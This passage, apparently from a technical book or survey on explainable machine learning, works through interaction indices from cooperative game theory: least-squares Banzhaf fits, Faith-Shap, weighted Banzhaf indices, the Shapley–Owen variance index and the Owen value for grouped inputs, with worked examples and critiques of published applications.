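The parity of four inputs showed that the scores of single inputs and pairs can miss everything a network does. To measure how much they miss, we can build a simple function from the scores and compare it with v on every coalition. The Banzhaf scores give the best such function when all coalitions count equally.

In 1992, Hammer and Holzman worked out the simplest case in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory*. They approximate v by a constant plus a number cᵢ for each input present, and choose the constant and the cᵢ to minimize the sum of squared errors over all 2ⁿ coalitions. This is ordinary regression with one row per coalition.

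In the best fit, the errors must average zero over all coalitions, since otherwise a different constant would fit better. They must also average zero over the coalitions that contain input i, since otherwise a different cᵢ would fit better, so they average zero over the coalitions without i as well. Adding i therefore raises the output by the same average amount in the fit as in v. This amount is cᵢ in the fit and the Banzhaf value in v, so the two are equal. Hammer and Holzman compare the fit to a tangent plane, except that it matches a function's average value and average slopes instead of its value and slopes at one point. They add that researchers on electrical circuits had an essentially equivalent result by 1965, the year of Banzhaf's article.

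Let xᵢ be 1 if input i is present and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to the worked game is

$$-\tfrac{5}{16} - \tfrac18 x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac18 x_3 + \tfrac38 x_4 + \tfrac38 x_5.$$

It accounts for 48% of the variance of v over all coalitions. For the intact input it gives about 1.19, whereas the true output is 3.

A better fit needs terms for pairs, such as x₁x₃, or for larger sets. Hammer and Holzman also solved the problem for pairs. Marichal and Mathonet (2007), in *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*, credit Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens with the solution for sets of any size. If the fit allows sets of up to k inputs, the coefficient for each set of exactly k inputs is that set's Banzhaf interaction index.

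### Why only the largest sets match

The smaller sets get different coefficients, and the reason is easiest to see if one measures each input from the halfway point between absent and present. Since the Banzhaf scores are the derivatives of the multilinear extension at the centre of the cube, its Taylor expansion around that point is

$$v(x) = \sum_{T\subseteq N} I_B(T)\prod_{i\in T}\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big).$$

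Each product is a parity function multiplied by a constant, so products for different sets are uncorrelated over uniformly random coalitions. In a regression with uncorrelated terms, leaving some out does not change the best coefficients of the others. The best fit of degree k therefore keeps only the terms for sets of up to k inputs.

To get ordinary coefficients, one has to multiply out the products. For a pair,

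$$\big(x_i-\tfrac12\big)\big(x_j-\tfrac12\big) = x_ix_j - \tfrac12x_i - \tfrac12x_j + \tfrac14,$$

so every pair term also changes the coefficients of its two members and the constant. In general, the coefficient of S in the fit of degree k is

$$a_k(S) = \sum_{T\supseteq S,\ |T|\le k}\big(-\tfrac12\big)^{|T|-|S|}\,I_B(T).$$

If S has k members, the only term in this sum is the one for S itself, so the coefficient equals the Banzhaf score of S. If S is smaller, the sum also includes a term for every larger set, up to size k, that contains S.

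The nose (input 4) in the worked game has a Banzhaf value of 3/8. Its pairs with the two eyes and the mouth score 3/4 each, so its coefficient in the quadratic fit is 3/8 − (1/2)(9/4) = −3/4. The mouth and the eyes also end up at −3/4. The whole fit is

$$\tfrac{9}{16} + x_2 - \tfrac34(x_1+x_3+x_4+x_5) - \tfrac14x_1x_3 + \tfrac34(x_1x_4+x_1x_5+x_3x_4+x_3x_5+x_4x_5).$$

The nose's two values differ in sign because they measure different effects. The value 3/8 is its average effect when every other input is present half the time, while −3/4 is the fit's predicted effect of adding the nose to a fully masked picture. The true effect there is 0, so the fit is poor in that case. Overall, the fit accounts for 74% of the variance and gives about 2.06 for the intact input.

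### Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues propose using all the coefficients of the fitted polynomial as the explanation, and they call the result Faith-Banzhaf. The user first picks the largest set size ℓ, and the score of each set S is its coefficient in the best fit of degree ℓ. In terms of the Möbius coefficients, this is

$$a_\ell(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{\ell-|S|}\sum_{T\supset S,\ |T|>\ell}\binom{|T|-|S|-1}{\ell-|S|}\frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}.$$

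Thies and colleagues (2026) use the same formula. Each score is the set's own Möbius coefficient plus a share of the effects of sets too large for the fit to include.

Tsai and colleagues show why the smaller sets need adjusting with a game in which eleven people work on a task. Each person adds 1, conflict within each pair subtracts 0.2, and a person working alone earns nothing. The payoff is positive for any group of two to ten people. The Banzhaf scores are 0.009 per person and −0.21 per pair, which Tsai and colleagues consider misleading because the scores make it look as if people can only do harm. Faith-Banzhaf gives 1.08 per person and the same −0.21 per pair.

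This is a fair warning against adding up Banzhaf scores as if they started from an empty group, but it is a weak argument against the scores themselves, because both sets of numbers describe the same fitted function. The 0.009 is correct for someone who joins a half-full group, where conflicts with about five others cancel that person's contribution, while the 1.08 is for someone who joins an empty group. One can convert either set into the other, as Baniecki and colleagues do when they turn their pairwise explanations into ordinary heat maps.

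Faith-Shap, which Tsai and colleagues prefer, fits the same kind of polynomial with a different objective. The fit must be exact for the fully masked input and for the intact input, which ensures that the scores of all nonempty sets add up to v(N) − v(∅). Each other coalition T gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|T|}\,|T|\,(n-|T|)}.$$

With five inputs, a coalition of one or four inputs has three times the weight of a coalition of two or three.

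The unequal weights are necessary. Hammer and Holzman solved the linear problem with equal weights and an exact fit on the empty and full sets, and found that the solution adds the same amount to every Banzhaf value. In the worked game, the Banzhaf values fall short of the total by 1.5, so each input would get another 0.3. The hair would score 1.3, although it always adds exactly 1. Faith-Shap's weights avoid this problem and give the Shapley value for ℓ = 1.

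For ℓ = 2, Faith-Shap gives the eyes a pair score of −0.1 and the other five pairs among the facial features 0.9 each. The hair gets 1, each facial feature gets −0.6, and the scores add up to 3. The eyes' score of −0.1 lies between their Banzhaf score of −0.25 and their Shapley score of 0. Tsai and colleagues explain this by showing that, for the largest sets, Faith-Shap averages the derivative along the diagonal of the cube, as the Shapley interaction index does, but with more weight near the middle. For pairs the weight is 6λ(1 − λ), and the weighted average of the eyes' derivative, −1 + 3λ², is −0.1.

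### Keeping each input with probability p

The regression also works when coalitions have unequal weights. *Approximating Pseudo-Boolean Functions on Non-Uniform Domains* considers such weights for machine learning and evolutionary computation, where people often replace a function that is slow to compute with a faster one. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* uses them to define an interaction index. If each input is present with probability p, independently of the others, then a coalition T occurs with probability p^|T|(1 − p)^(n−|T|), which is its weight in the regression.

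The argument about uncorrelated terms still holds if one measures each input from p instead of 1/2. The coefficients of the largest sets in the fit are the weighted Banzhaf interactions:

$$I_p(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} p^{|T|}(1-p)^{n-|S|-|T|}\,\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T\supseteq S} p^{|T|-|S|}\,m(T).$$

The second form follows as it did for the Banzhaf interaction index, with p in place of 1/2. Setting p = 1/2 gives the ordinary Banzhaf interaction index, p = 0 leaves only m(S), and p = 1 gives the joint effect of S in the intact input.

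For the eyes in the worked game, the formula gives −1 + 3p². This is the earlier curve along the diagonal of the cube, which changes sign at p = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The table compares the eyes with three other pairs from the examples so far.

| Pair | Formula | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | Average over p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eyes | −1 + 3p² | −0.73 | −0.25 | +0.47 | 0 |
| Nose and mouth | 3p² | +0.27 | +0.75 | +1.47 | +1 |
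| Two large members, Nassau County | 1 − 2p | +0.40 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Any two inputs, parity of four | −2(1 − 2p)² | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.67 |

The Nassau pair changes sign at p = 1/2, in the opposite direction from the eyes. For these pairs, a modest change in p turns synergy into redundancy or the reverse.

Each input can also have its own probability pᵢ. The factor p^(|T|−|S|) then becomes the product of pᵢ over the members of T outside S. Two inputs that play identical roles in the network can get different scores, so the index is symmetric only if all probabilities are equal.

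### The Shapley interaction index as an average over p

The last column of the table contains the Shapley interaction indices, because averaging over a common p is the same as averaging along the diagonal of the cube. The Möbius form gives the same result, since the average of p^k over p from 0 to 1 is 1/(k + 1):

$$\int_0^1 I_p(S)\,dp = \sum_{T\supseteq S} m(T)\int_0^1 p^{|T|-|S|}\,dp = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{|T|-|S|+1} = I(S).$$

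The weights on coalitions tell the same story. If one first draws p at random and then keeps each of the n − |S| other inputs with that probability, every size of coalition is equally likely, as in the original definition of the index:

$$\binom{n-|S|}{t}\int_0^1 p^t(1-p)^{n-|S|-t}\,dp = \frac{1}{n-|S|+1}.$$

The eyes have a Shapley score of 0 because the negative and positive parts of the curve −1 + 3p² each have an area of about 0.385. The average also explains the surprising −2/3 for the parity of four inputs. The weighted Banzhaf score for that function is zero at p = 1/2 and negative everywhere else, so its average is negative.

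*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) uses the identity to compute Shapley interactions for models made of decision trees. It evaluates the weighted Banzhaf interaction at a few well-chosen values of p and takes a weighted sum of the results. For the eyes, two values are enough. The scores at p ≈ 0.211 and p ≈ 0.789 are −0.866 and +0.866, and their mean is exactly the Shapley score of 0.

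For someone who does not know p, the neutral choice of interaction index depends on whether all inputs share the same p. If they do, averaging over the unknown p gives the Shapley interaction index. If each input has its own unknown pᵢ, averaging over them separately gives the Banzhaf index. The interaction between the eyes is 0 in one case and −1/4 in the other.

### The case for keeping more than half of the inputs

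Baniecki and colleagues argue for p above 1/2 because heavily masked inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A picture becomes unrecognizable when most of its patches are removed, and a caption becomes ambiguous when most of its words are. A larger p gives more weight to coalitions close to the full input, which are more like the data the network was trained on.

The game with eleven people shows how much nearly empty coalitions can matter. Suppose each pair costs 0.1 instead of 0.2. The joint effect of any two people would be exactly −0.1 without the rule that nobody earns anything alone, and that rule changes the joint effect only when at most one other person is present. Yet the Shapley score is 0, because it gives groups that small a fifth of the total weight. The Banzhaf score is −0.114, and the weighted Banzhaf score at p = 0.7 is −0.1004. If the behaviour of nearly empty coalitions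 is an artefact of masking, the larger p removes almost all of its effect on the score.

Faith-Shap has a bigger problem here because its fit must exactly match the model's output on the fully masked input, which is the least realistic input. Baniecki and colleagues minimize an objective without this constraint. They call it p-faithfulness, and it is the expected squared error of the fitted polynomial over masks that keep each input with probability p. They also prefer this weighting of the masks because it lets them mask the image and the caption independently.

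The worked game shows the advantages and disadvantages of a larger p. The table gives the true output minus the fitted output for four quadratic fits, by the number of facial features present. Whether the hair is present doesn't change these differences, because every fit gets its effect exactly right.

| Fit | None | One | Two | Three | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.3 | −0.07 | +0.09 | −0.02 | −0.40 | +1.96 |
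| p = 0.5 (Faith-Banzhaf) | −0.56 | +0.19 | +0.19 | −0.56 | +0.94 |
| p = 0.7 | −2.16 | −0.10 | +0.49 | −0.40 | +0.25 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.90 | 0 |

Moving from p = 0.5 to p = 0.7 cuts the error for the complete face from 0.94 to 0.25, but produces an error of more than 2 when all four features are missing. Someone who accepts the argument about unfamiliar inputs can accept this because they don't need to explain the output for an empty picture. Baniecki and colleagues see the same shift in CLIP, where p = 0.7 does better with up to half of the input deleted and p = 0.3 does better when more is deleted.

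### What would justify a value of p?

The argument from unfamiliar inputs favors a higher p but doesn't determine its value. The smaller CLIP model in these experiments divides a picture into 49 patches. At p = 0.7, a typical mask removes about 15 of them, and fewer than one mask in 4,000 removes fewer than five. A photograph with 15 blank squares may not resemble the training data. If it doesn't, the same argument supports p = 0.9 or p = 0.99.

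Estimates from a fixed number of masks get noisier as p approaches 1, because measuring the joint effect of two inputs requires some masks in which both are missing. These make up 25% of masks at p = 0.5, 9% at p = 0.7 and only 1% at p = 0.9. In the limit, the index depends on just four outputs: the one for the intact input, the two with one member of the pair masked, and the one with both masked. For the eyes this gives +2, which describes the intact picture well but doesn't reflect how the interaction changes as other features disappear.

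Choosing the p with the smallest fitting error doesn't work, because the error is measured on different masks for each p. For the quadratic fits to the worked game, the expected squared error is 0.05 at p = 0.3, 0.18 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, and 0.02 at p = 0.9. It approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1, where almost all masks are the same and there is little left to fit. The share of variance explained doesn't help either, since it is 85% at p = 0.3, 74% at p = 0.5 and 87% at p = 0.7.

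Among these indices, only the one with p = 1/2 satisfies the 2-efficiency axiom, so an analyst who cares most about keeping totals stable when patches merge has a reason to choose it. But 2-efficiency is unrelated to whether the network's outputs on half-masked pictures are meaningful, and a user who doubts that they are will probably give up the axiom.

The values of pᵢ are easier to justify when inputs really do go missing. Suppose a hospital uses a model whose inputs are test results, and doctors order each test for a known share of patients. These shares are natural values for the pᵢ, and the index then describes joint effects in the situations where the model will be used. However, this treats tests as if they were ordered independently, and doctors tend to order certain tests together. The choice is even easier to justify for a model trained on randomly masked inputs, because the analyst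 can work out from the masking rate which masks were common in training.

Fixing a single p for all inputs is still more restrictive than necessary. Tsai and colleagues study all least-squares fits with finite weights that satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They find that the weights depend only on the probability that a given input is present and the probability that both inputs in a given pair are present. With independent masking, the second probability is the square of the first. If it is larger, the weights correspond to masks for which p varies from one mask to the next, following a beta distribution. An analyst who thinks that anything from 60% to 90% of the input could reasonably remain can therefore average over that range instead of picking one value.

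Without a convincing reason to choose one value of p, it makes sense to report the score at several. Each value needs its own fit, because a quadratic polynomial gives a pair the same joint effect in every context, so it cannot show how the score would change with p. Baniecki and colleagues mainly use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and find that no value requires more computation than another.

If the score changes sign between these values, the joint effect must be positive in some contexts and negative in others. The eyes would show such a change. Joint effects can also differ in sign across contexts without the score changing sign. For the parity of four inputs, the scores never become positive, although the joint effects are positive as often as negative.

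## Owen's pairwise measure and the Shapley–Owen index

Averaging a pair's joint effect over a common p gives the Shapley interaction index. Guillermo Owen took this average in 1972, decades before it had that name, and called the result the co-value of the pair. The term "Owen index" may refer to something else, however, because Guillermo Owen later proposed two measures for players who form groups, and the statistician Art Owen brought the Shapley value into another field in 2014. *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* (Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2019) combines the work of both men. Its abstract calls each of them "Owen", so readers can tell that there are two only from the journals and years.

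| Name | Origin | What it scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-value | Guillermo Owen, 1972 | A pair of players, by their average joint effect |
| Owen value | Guillermo Owen, 1977 | A single player, when players form groups in advance |
| Banzhaf–Owen value | Guillermo Owen, 1981 or 1982 (sources differ) | The same, with Banzhaf's weights |
| Shapley effect | Art Owen, 2014 | A single input, by the output variance it explains |
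| Shapley–Owen index | Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2019 | A set of inputs, by the output variance they explain |

The meaning of "Shapley–Owen" is not quite settled. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, use "Shapley–Owen value" for the Shapley interaction index of any game and "Shapley–Owen effect" for the version based on variance.

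### The co-value

The co-value averages the second derivative of Guillermo Owen's multilinear extension g along the diagonal of the cube:

$$q_{ij} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}(\lambda,\dots,\lambda)\,d\lambda = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\;\Delta_{\{i,j\}} v(T).$$

The sum on the right is the Shapley interaction index for a set of two, so the two measures are identical.

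*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* distinguishes this quantity from the "coalitional power" of a pair, which averages v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T). In the worked game, the hair and the nose have a co-value of 0 because they don't interact, but their coalitional power with the same weights is 1 + 3/4 = 7/4 because both affect the output.

Toshiaki Murofushi and Sadaaki Soneda later rediscovered Owen's formula and interpreted it as a measure of interaction. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits Michel Grabisch with extending it to larger sets in 1997, two years before he and Roubens published their axioms.

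### Explained variance as the payoff

Art Owen's contribution belongs to sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty about a model's inputs carries over to its output. The inputs X₁, …, Xₙ are random, and the analyst wants to know which of them account for the variance of the output f(X). Owen made this a game in which the payoff of a set S is the variance that its members explain:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\big).$$

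For each possible setting of the inputs in S, we average f over the values that the other inputs could then take. The variance of these averages is v(S). It is 0 when S is empty and Var(f) when S contains every input. The Shapley values of this game are called the Shapley effects, and they add up to Var(f). None is negative, because adding an input to S never reduces v(S).

Rabitti and Borgonovo use the same payoff in the Shapley interaction index. For a pair, their index is the co-value formula with this v, and larger sets follow in the same way. This v describes the model over a whole distribution of inputs, whereas in the earlier games v described one picture under different masks, so the index cannot explain a single prediction.

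Borgonovo and colleagues show that the Shapley–Owen index is the average of interaction scores for single cases. For one case x, let the payoff of S be the squared difference between E[f | X_S = x_S] and the overall mean of f. Averaged over all cases, this payoff equals v(S). Because the interaction formula is linear in the payoff, averaging the single cases' scores gives the index.

When the inputs are independent, the Möbius coefficient of a set T is its variance component σ²_T, the part of the variance that comes from T's members acting jointly and from no smaller set. The index then becomes

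$$\phi_S = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{\sigma_T^2}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so with independent inputs the index doesn't separate synergy from redundancy. For both AND and OR of two independent inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, each input alone explains 1/16 of a unit of variance and the two together explain 3/16, so the index is +1/16. The joint effects were +1 for AND and −1 for OR, but squaring removes the sign. A positive score here means only that the function is not a sum of separate effects.

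In return, joint effects of opposite sign do not cancel in the Shapley–Owen index, whereas they can in the Shapley interaction index. Suppose a separate fair coin flip decides whether each input of the worked game is present, and let f be the resulting score. The eyes then have a Shapley interaction index of 0, but their Shapley–Owen index is 13/256 ≈ 0.051, about 7% of f's total variance of 175/256 ≈ 0.68.

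### A product and a copy

Scores can be negative again when the inputs are dependent, for a reason unrelated to how the function combines them. Two small models show this. In both, X₁ and X₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability.

The first model is f = X₁·X₂ with independent inputs. Knowing only X₁ doesn't help predict f, because the average of f is still 0, and the same is true of X₂. The two inputs together determine f. The payoffs are therefore 0 for each input and 1 for the pair, and the index is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

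In the second model, f = X₁, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Either input alone determines the output, so each explains the full variance of 1, as does the pair. The index is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, although the function uses only one input. Each input gets a Shapley effect of 1/2. Masking the inputs with a fixed baseline instead would give X₂ no effect and an interaction of 0.

The +1 comes from the function and the −1 from the data. In most applications both contribute, and the index measures their combined effect. If X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ, they agree with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

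| Function | Index | ρ = −1/2 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1/3 | ρ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X₁X₂ | 1 − ρ² | +0.75 | +1 | +0.89 | 0 |
| X₁ | −ρ² | −0.25 | 0 | −0.11 | −1 |
| X₁ + X₂ | −2ρ(1 + ρ) | +0.50 | 0 | −0.89 | −4 |
| X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ | (1 + ρ)(1 − 3ρ) | +1.25 | +1 | 0 | −4 |

The sum X₁ + X₂ contains no interaction, but it scores +0.50 when ρ = −1/2. The inputs then tend to offset each other, so each alone explains only 1/4 of the variance. Rabitti derives the same pattern for normally distributed inputs in his doctoral thesis, *Computer Experiments*. Following other statisticians, he calls an interaction that appears in a linear function spurious.

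The last function has the opposite problem. It contains a product term, but at ρ = 1/3 the overlap between the inputs cancels that term's contribution, so the index is 0. One can't tell from the index whether the function combines its inputs unless one knows how they depend on each other.

Correlation can also move a score from one pair to another. Rabitti takes f = X₁ + X₂X₃ with normally distributed inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, where X₁ and X₃ have correlation ρ and X₂ is independent of both. The pair {2,3}, which the function multiplies, scores 1 − ρ²/2. The pair {1,2} scores ρ²/2, although the function only adds X₁. At ρ = 1 both pairs score 1/2. Rabitti considers this reasonable because X₁ and X₃ are then the same variable, and nobody could tell X₂X₃ from X₁X₂ using the data.

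### A sign that depends on the payoff

A second payoff is common in sensitivity analysis. It is the variance that remains, on average, when one knows every input outside S:

$$\bar v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(X)\mid X_{N\setminus S})\big].$$

Both payoffs give the same Shapley effects. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (Ruess, 2024) extends this result to the Shapley–Owen index, but the extension fails for pairs. In the product model, each input alone now has a payoff of 1, because the output stays completely uncertain until both inputs are known. The pair also has a payoff of 1, so the index is −1. For the copied input, the single payoffs are 0 and the index is +1. The other payoff gives +1 for the product model and −1 for the copied input.

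Rabitti points out the sign reversal for two independent inputs, but it holds for every pair in every model. A pair's joint effect in a context T under one payoff is minus its joint effect under the other payoff in the context of all inputs outside T and the pair. Both contexts have the same Shapley weight, so the index changes sign. Anyone who calls a pair "synergistic" or "antagonistic" on this basis therefore needs to name the payoff. Rabitti leaves open which payoff is best for measuring interactions.

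### Is the mixture a fault?

Supporters of the index point to a weakness in the standard variance-based measures, Sobol' indices, which divide the variance into parts for single inputs, pairs and larger sets. This division is unique only when the inputs are independent. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) presents Shapley effects as a way to avoid this problem. Ruess objects to one proposed generalization of the variance decomposition because it can give an input negative importance, which ranks it below inputs that the function ignores. The Shapley–Owen index needs no decomposition, only an output with finite variance.

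It is also useful in practice for measuring how much more one learns from two inputs together than from each separately. If two medical tests nearly always agree, a hospital may want to know that the second is redundant, whatever the network does with it. A fairness audit may even aim to credit an input the model does not use. If a lender's model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, and postcode reveals ethnicity, an auditor would want ethnicity to receive some of the credit.

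The objection is that the two sources cannot be separated afterwards. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this first among the drawbacks of Shapley effects. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that the problem is hard to fix because, without a unique decomposition, nobody can verify a split of the gain in explained variance into an input's own effect, its interactions and its dependence on other inputs.

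The objection seems decisive if the index is meant to explain how a network computes its output. An engineer who found a score of −1 for the copied input and looked for where the network combines X₁ and X₂ would find nothing. A partial remedy is to compute the index twice, once on the real data and once after shuffling each input separately across the cases, which removes the dependence. For X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂ at ρ = 1/3, the scores would be 0 and 1, and the difference would show how much of the interaction the dependence had hidden. But shuffling can produce unrealistic cases, such as a 20-year-old with a pensioner's medical history, and the network's output for these may be as unreliable as for a heavily masked picture.

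### Applications to fairness and biomanufacturing

Interaction indices are well suited to assessing fairness because a decision rule can treat two attributes acceptably one at a time and still discriminate against a combination of them. Ruess cites the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of a lawsuit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, all of them white, during the years when it hired no Black women. The product model above is an extreme case of such a rule, since neither attribute has an effect on average but the two together completely determine the output.

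Ruess proposes setting limits on the Shapley–Owen scores of sensitive sets of attributes, and illustrates this with a logical rule whose decision equals X₂ if X₁ is true and X₃ if X₁ is false. The three inputs are independent fair coin tosses. The pairs {1,2} and {1,3} each score 1/16, and {2,3} scores 0. Ruess concludes that X₂ and X₃ have no effect as a pair and that the decision is "completely unbiased" with respect to them.

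That conclusion is wrong. When X₂ and X₃ are both true the decision is always yes, and when both are false it is always no. Together they explain a variance of 1/8, which is half of the total. The score is 0 because their average effects add up without any interaction. An auditor who wants to know whether a pair of attributes influences decisions should look at v({2,3}), and use the Shapley–Owen index only to check whether that influence goes beyond the separate effects.

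In *Sensitivity Analysis on Interaction Effects of Policy-Augmented Bayesian Networks*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) model a biomanufacturing process as a chain of states and control actions over time, with random disturbances as the inputs. They note that Rabitti and Borgonovo had tested the index on models with at most three inputs. Zhao and colleagues' linear test model has six random factors and therefore 15 pairs, and they use its exact scores to check their sampling method. The main obstacle to larger models is the computation needed to estimate explained variance for many subsets of inputs. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) presents an algorithm that estimates the scores of all sets.

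Zhao and colleagues' second model describes a cell culture in which immature cells turn into the product while an inhibitor builds up and slows growth. Its three states are the densities of the immature cells and the product, and the concentration of the inhibitor. At each decision time, the operator halves the inhibitor concentration by dilution. The output is the final product density minus the cost of dilution. The acidity of the culture affects all three states, so Zhao and colleagues use it to make the states' disturbances dependent, and compare no, low and strong dependence.

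Pairs of early disturbances score higher than pairs of late ones, because the process has more time to amplify them. The scores also grow in magnitude as the dependence becomes stronger. Zhao and colleagues take this growth as evidence that the index can measure interactions. It is weaker evidence than they take it to be, because the score for f = X₁, which is −ρ², also grows in magnitude with dependence even though the function has no interaction. Their practical advice doesn't depend on whether the growth comes from interaction. Under strong dependence, the correlation between the disturbances to product and inhibitor lowers the variance of the output, so they suggest controlling the product density according to the inhibitor concentration.

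### A neural network that prices health insurance

Borgonovo and colleagues apply the index to a small neural network that predicts health insurance premiums from ten inputs, such as age, weight, chronic diseases and the number of major operations. The network has two layers, the first with ten nodes and the second with one. The data cover 986 policyholders, three quarters of them in the training set. The network accounts for 93% of the variance in premiums on the training data and 80% on the test data.

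The interaction between age and number of operations is measured in two ways, first with the Shapley interaction index for one policyholder at a time, using the average policyholder as the baseline. The score is positive for older people, which means that being over 50 and having had at least two operations together raise the predicted premium by more than the sum of their separate effects. No other pair of features has a larger local effect.

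The second is the Shapley–Owen index over the whole dataset. Borgonovo and colleagues estimate it by averaging the network's predictions over groups of policyholders with similar values of the known inputs. Age and number of operations now have a strongly negative score, and the largest negative contributions come from people over 60 who have had two or three operations. Borgonovo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two inputs carry redundant information about premiums.

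The two results don't contradict each other. The Shapley–Owen index is never negative when inputs are independent, so apart from estimation error, the negative score must come from dependence between the inputs. Older people have presumably had more operations, so knowing a policyholder's age leaves less to learn from the number of operations. A policyholder who took the negative score to mean that the network raises the price less for operations in old age would be wrong, because it raises the price more.

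## Inputs that come in groups: the Owen value and the interaction index built on it

When inputs overlap, as age and number of operations do in the insurance data, an analyst can group them before computing scores. Grouping also makes sense for inputs that mean little on their own, such as the word pieces of one word or the 0/1 columns that together encode one category. In 1977, Guillermo Owen introduced a value for players who form such groups, or unions, in advance. Other researchers later built a pairwise interaction index on this value. The sign of that index can differ from the signs of the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices.

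There are several ways to choose the unions. Naudot and colleagues suggest grouping correlated features or measurements from the same sensor. Davila-Pena, Saavedra-Nieves and Casas-Méndez (2024), in *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems*, mention a driving model in which the features of the vehicle form one union. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, cluster features by how strongly they depend on one another in the data. They worry that when a model has many dependent features, the credit is split among so many that each ranks below less useful features. They tested their method on seven features constructed in three groups. Clustering with a measure based on mutual information, which also detects nonlinear dependence, recovered the three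 groups, while clustering by ordinary correlation at the same threshold produced six.

### The quotient game

Let the unions S₁, …, Sₘ partition the inputs, and let M = {1, …, m} be the set of their labels. In the quotient game, each union acts as one player:

$$v^{P}(R) = v\Big(\bigcup_{r\in R} S_r\Big), \qquad R\subseteq M.$$

Suppose the unions in the worked game are A = {1,2}, B = {3} and C = {4,5}. A groups one eye with the hair, B contains only the other eye, and C groups the nose with the mouth. The 32 coalitions of inputs reduce to eight coalitions of unions.

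| Unions in place | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The Shapley values of this game are 3/2 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. Naudot and colleagues warn that a group can score high either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually. Here, union A gets 1 of its 3/2 points from the hair, which interacts with nothing, while union C gets its whole score from an AND of the nose and the mouth. To measure the interaction between unions, one can apply an ordinary interaction index to the quotient game. The Shapley interaction index gives 1/2 for the pair A and B, and 3/2 for each of the other two pairs.

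Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the unions are statistically independent, the quotient game is the same whether one draws the fill-in values for missing inputs from the whole dataset or only from cases that agree with the inputs still in place. Ungrouped scores can differ between the two methods. Their example is the model f = X₂X₃, where all inputs have mean 0, X₁ and X₂ may depend on each other, and X₃ is independent of both. With unions {1,2} and {3}, each union gets X₂X₃/2 in the quotient game under both methods. Adding up the ordinary Shapley values of inputs 1 and 2 instead gives X₂X₃/2 under the first method and X₂X₃/2 − E[X₂ | X₁]X₃/6 under the second.

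### The Owen value

The quotient game gives no scores for single inputs. The Owen value supplies them by applying the Shapley value twice, first between the unions and then within each one. For an input i in union Sⱼ, it is

$$Ow_i = \sum_{R\subseteq M\setminus\{j\}} \frac{1}{m\binom{m-1}{|R|}} \sum_{T\subseteq S_j\setminus\{i\}} \frac{\Delta_i v(Q_R\cup T)}{|S_j|\binom{|S_j|-1}{|T|}},$$

where Q_R contains all inputs of the unions in R. The other unions enter or stay out whole, while the union of i can be partly present.

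Miroshnikov and colleagues describe the two stages as two games. For each subset T of a union, one replaces the union by T and computes the Shapley value of T against the other unions. This value is the worth of T in a second game, played inside the union, and the Shapley value of that second game divides the union's share among its members. In union C, the nose alone is worth 0, the mouth alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1, so each gets 1/2. In union A, the eye is worth 1/2, the hair 1, and the two together 3/2, so the eye gets 1/2 and the hair gets 1.

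For hand calculation, the Möbius form is easier. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, give it as

$$Ow_i = \sum_{T\ni i}\frac{m(T)}{u_T\,|S_j\cap T|},$$

where u_T is the number of unions with at least one member in T. Each coefficient is divided equally among those unions, and then equally among the members of T in each union. The large AND of the worked game is worth 3 and involves all three unions, so each union gets 1. Each eye keeps the whole point of its union, while the nose and mouth have to share theirs. Adding −1/2 for each eye from the smaller AND, and 1 for the hair, gives the Owen values (1/2, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2).

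The Owen values add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the values within a union add up to that union's Shapley value in the quotient game. If every union has one member, or if all inputs belong to a single union, the Owen value equals the Shapley value.

Owen showed that his value is the only one with the following five properties. The first three are efficiency, additivity and a score of zero for inputs that never change the output. The fourth is that two inputs in the same union get the same score if their roles are interchangeable. The fifth is that two unions get the same total, whatever their sizes, if their roles in the quotient game are interchangeable. This fifth property explains why grouping lowers the scores of the nose and mouth from 3/4 to 1/2 each. Their union counts as one participant in the large AND, as does the eye that forms a union by itself.

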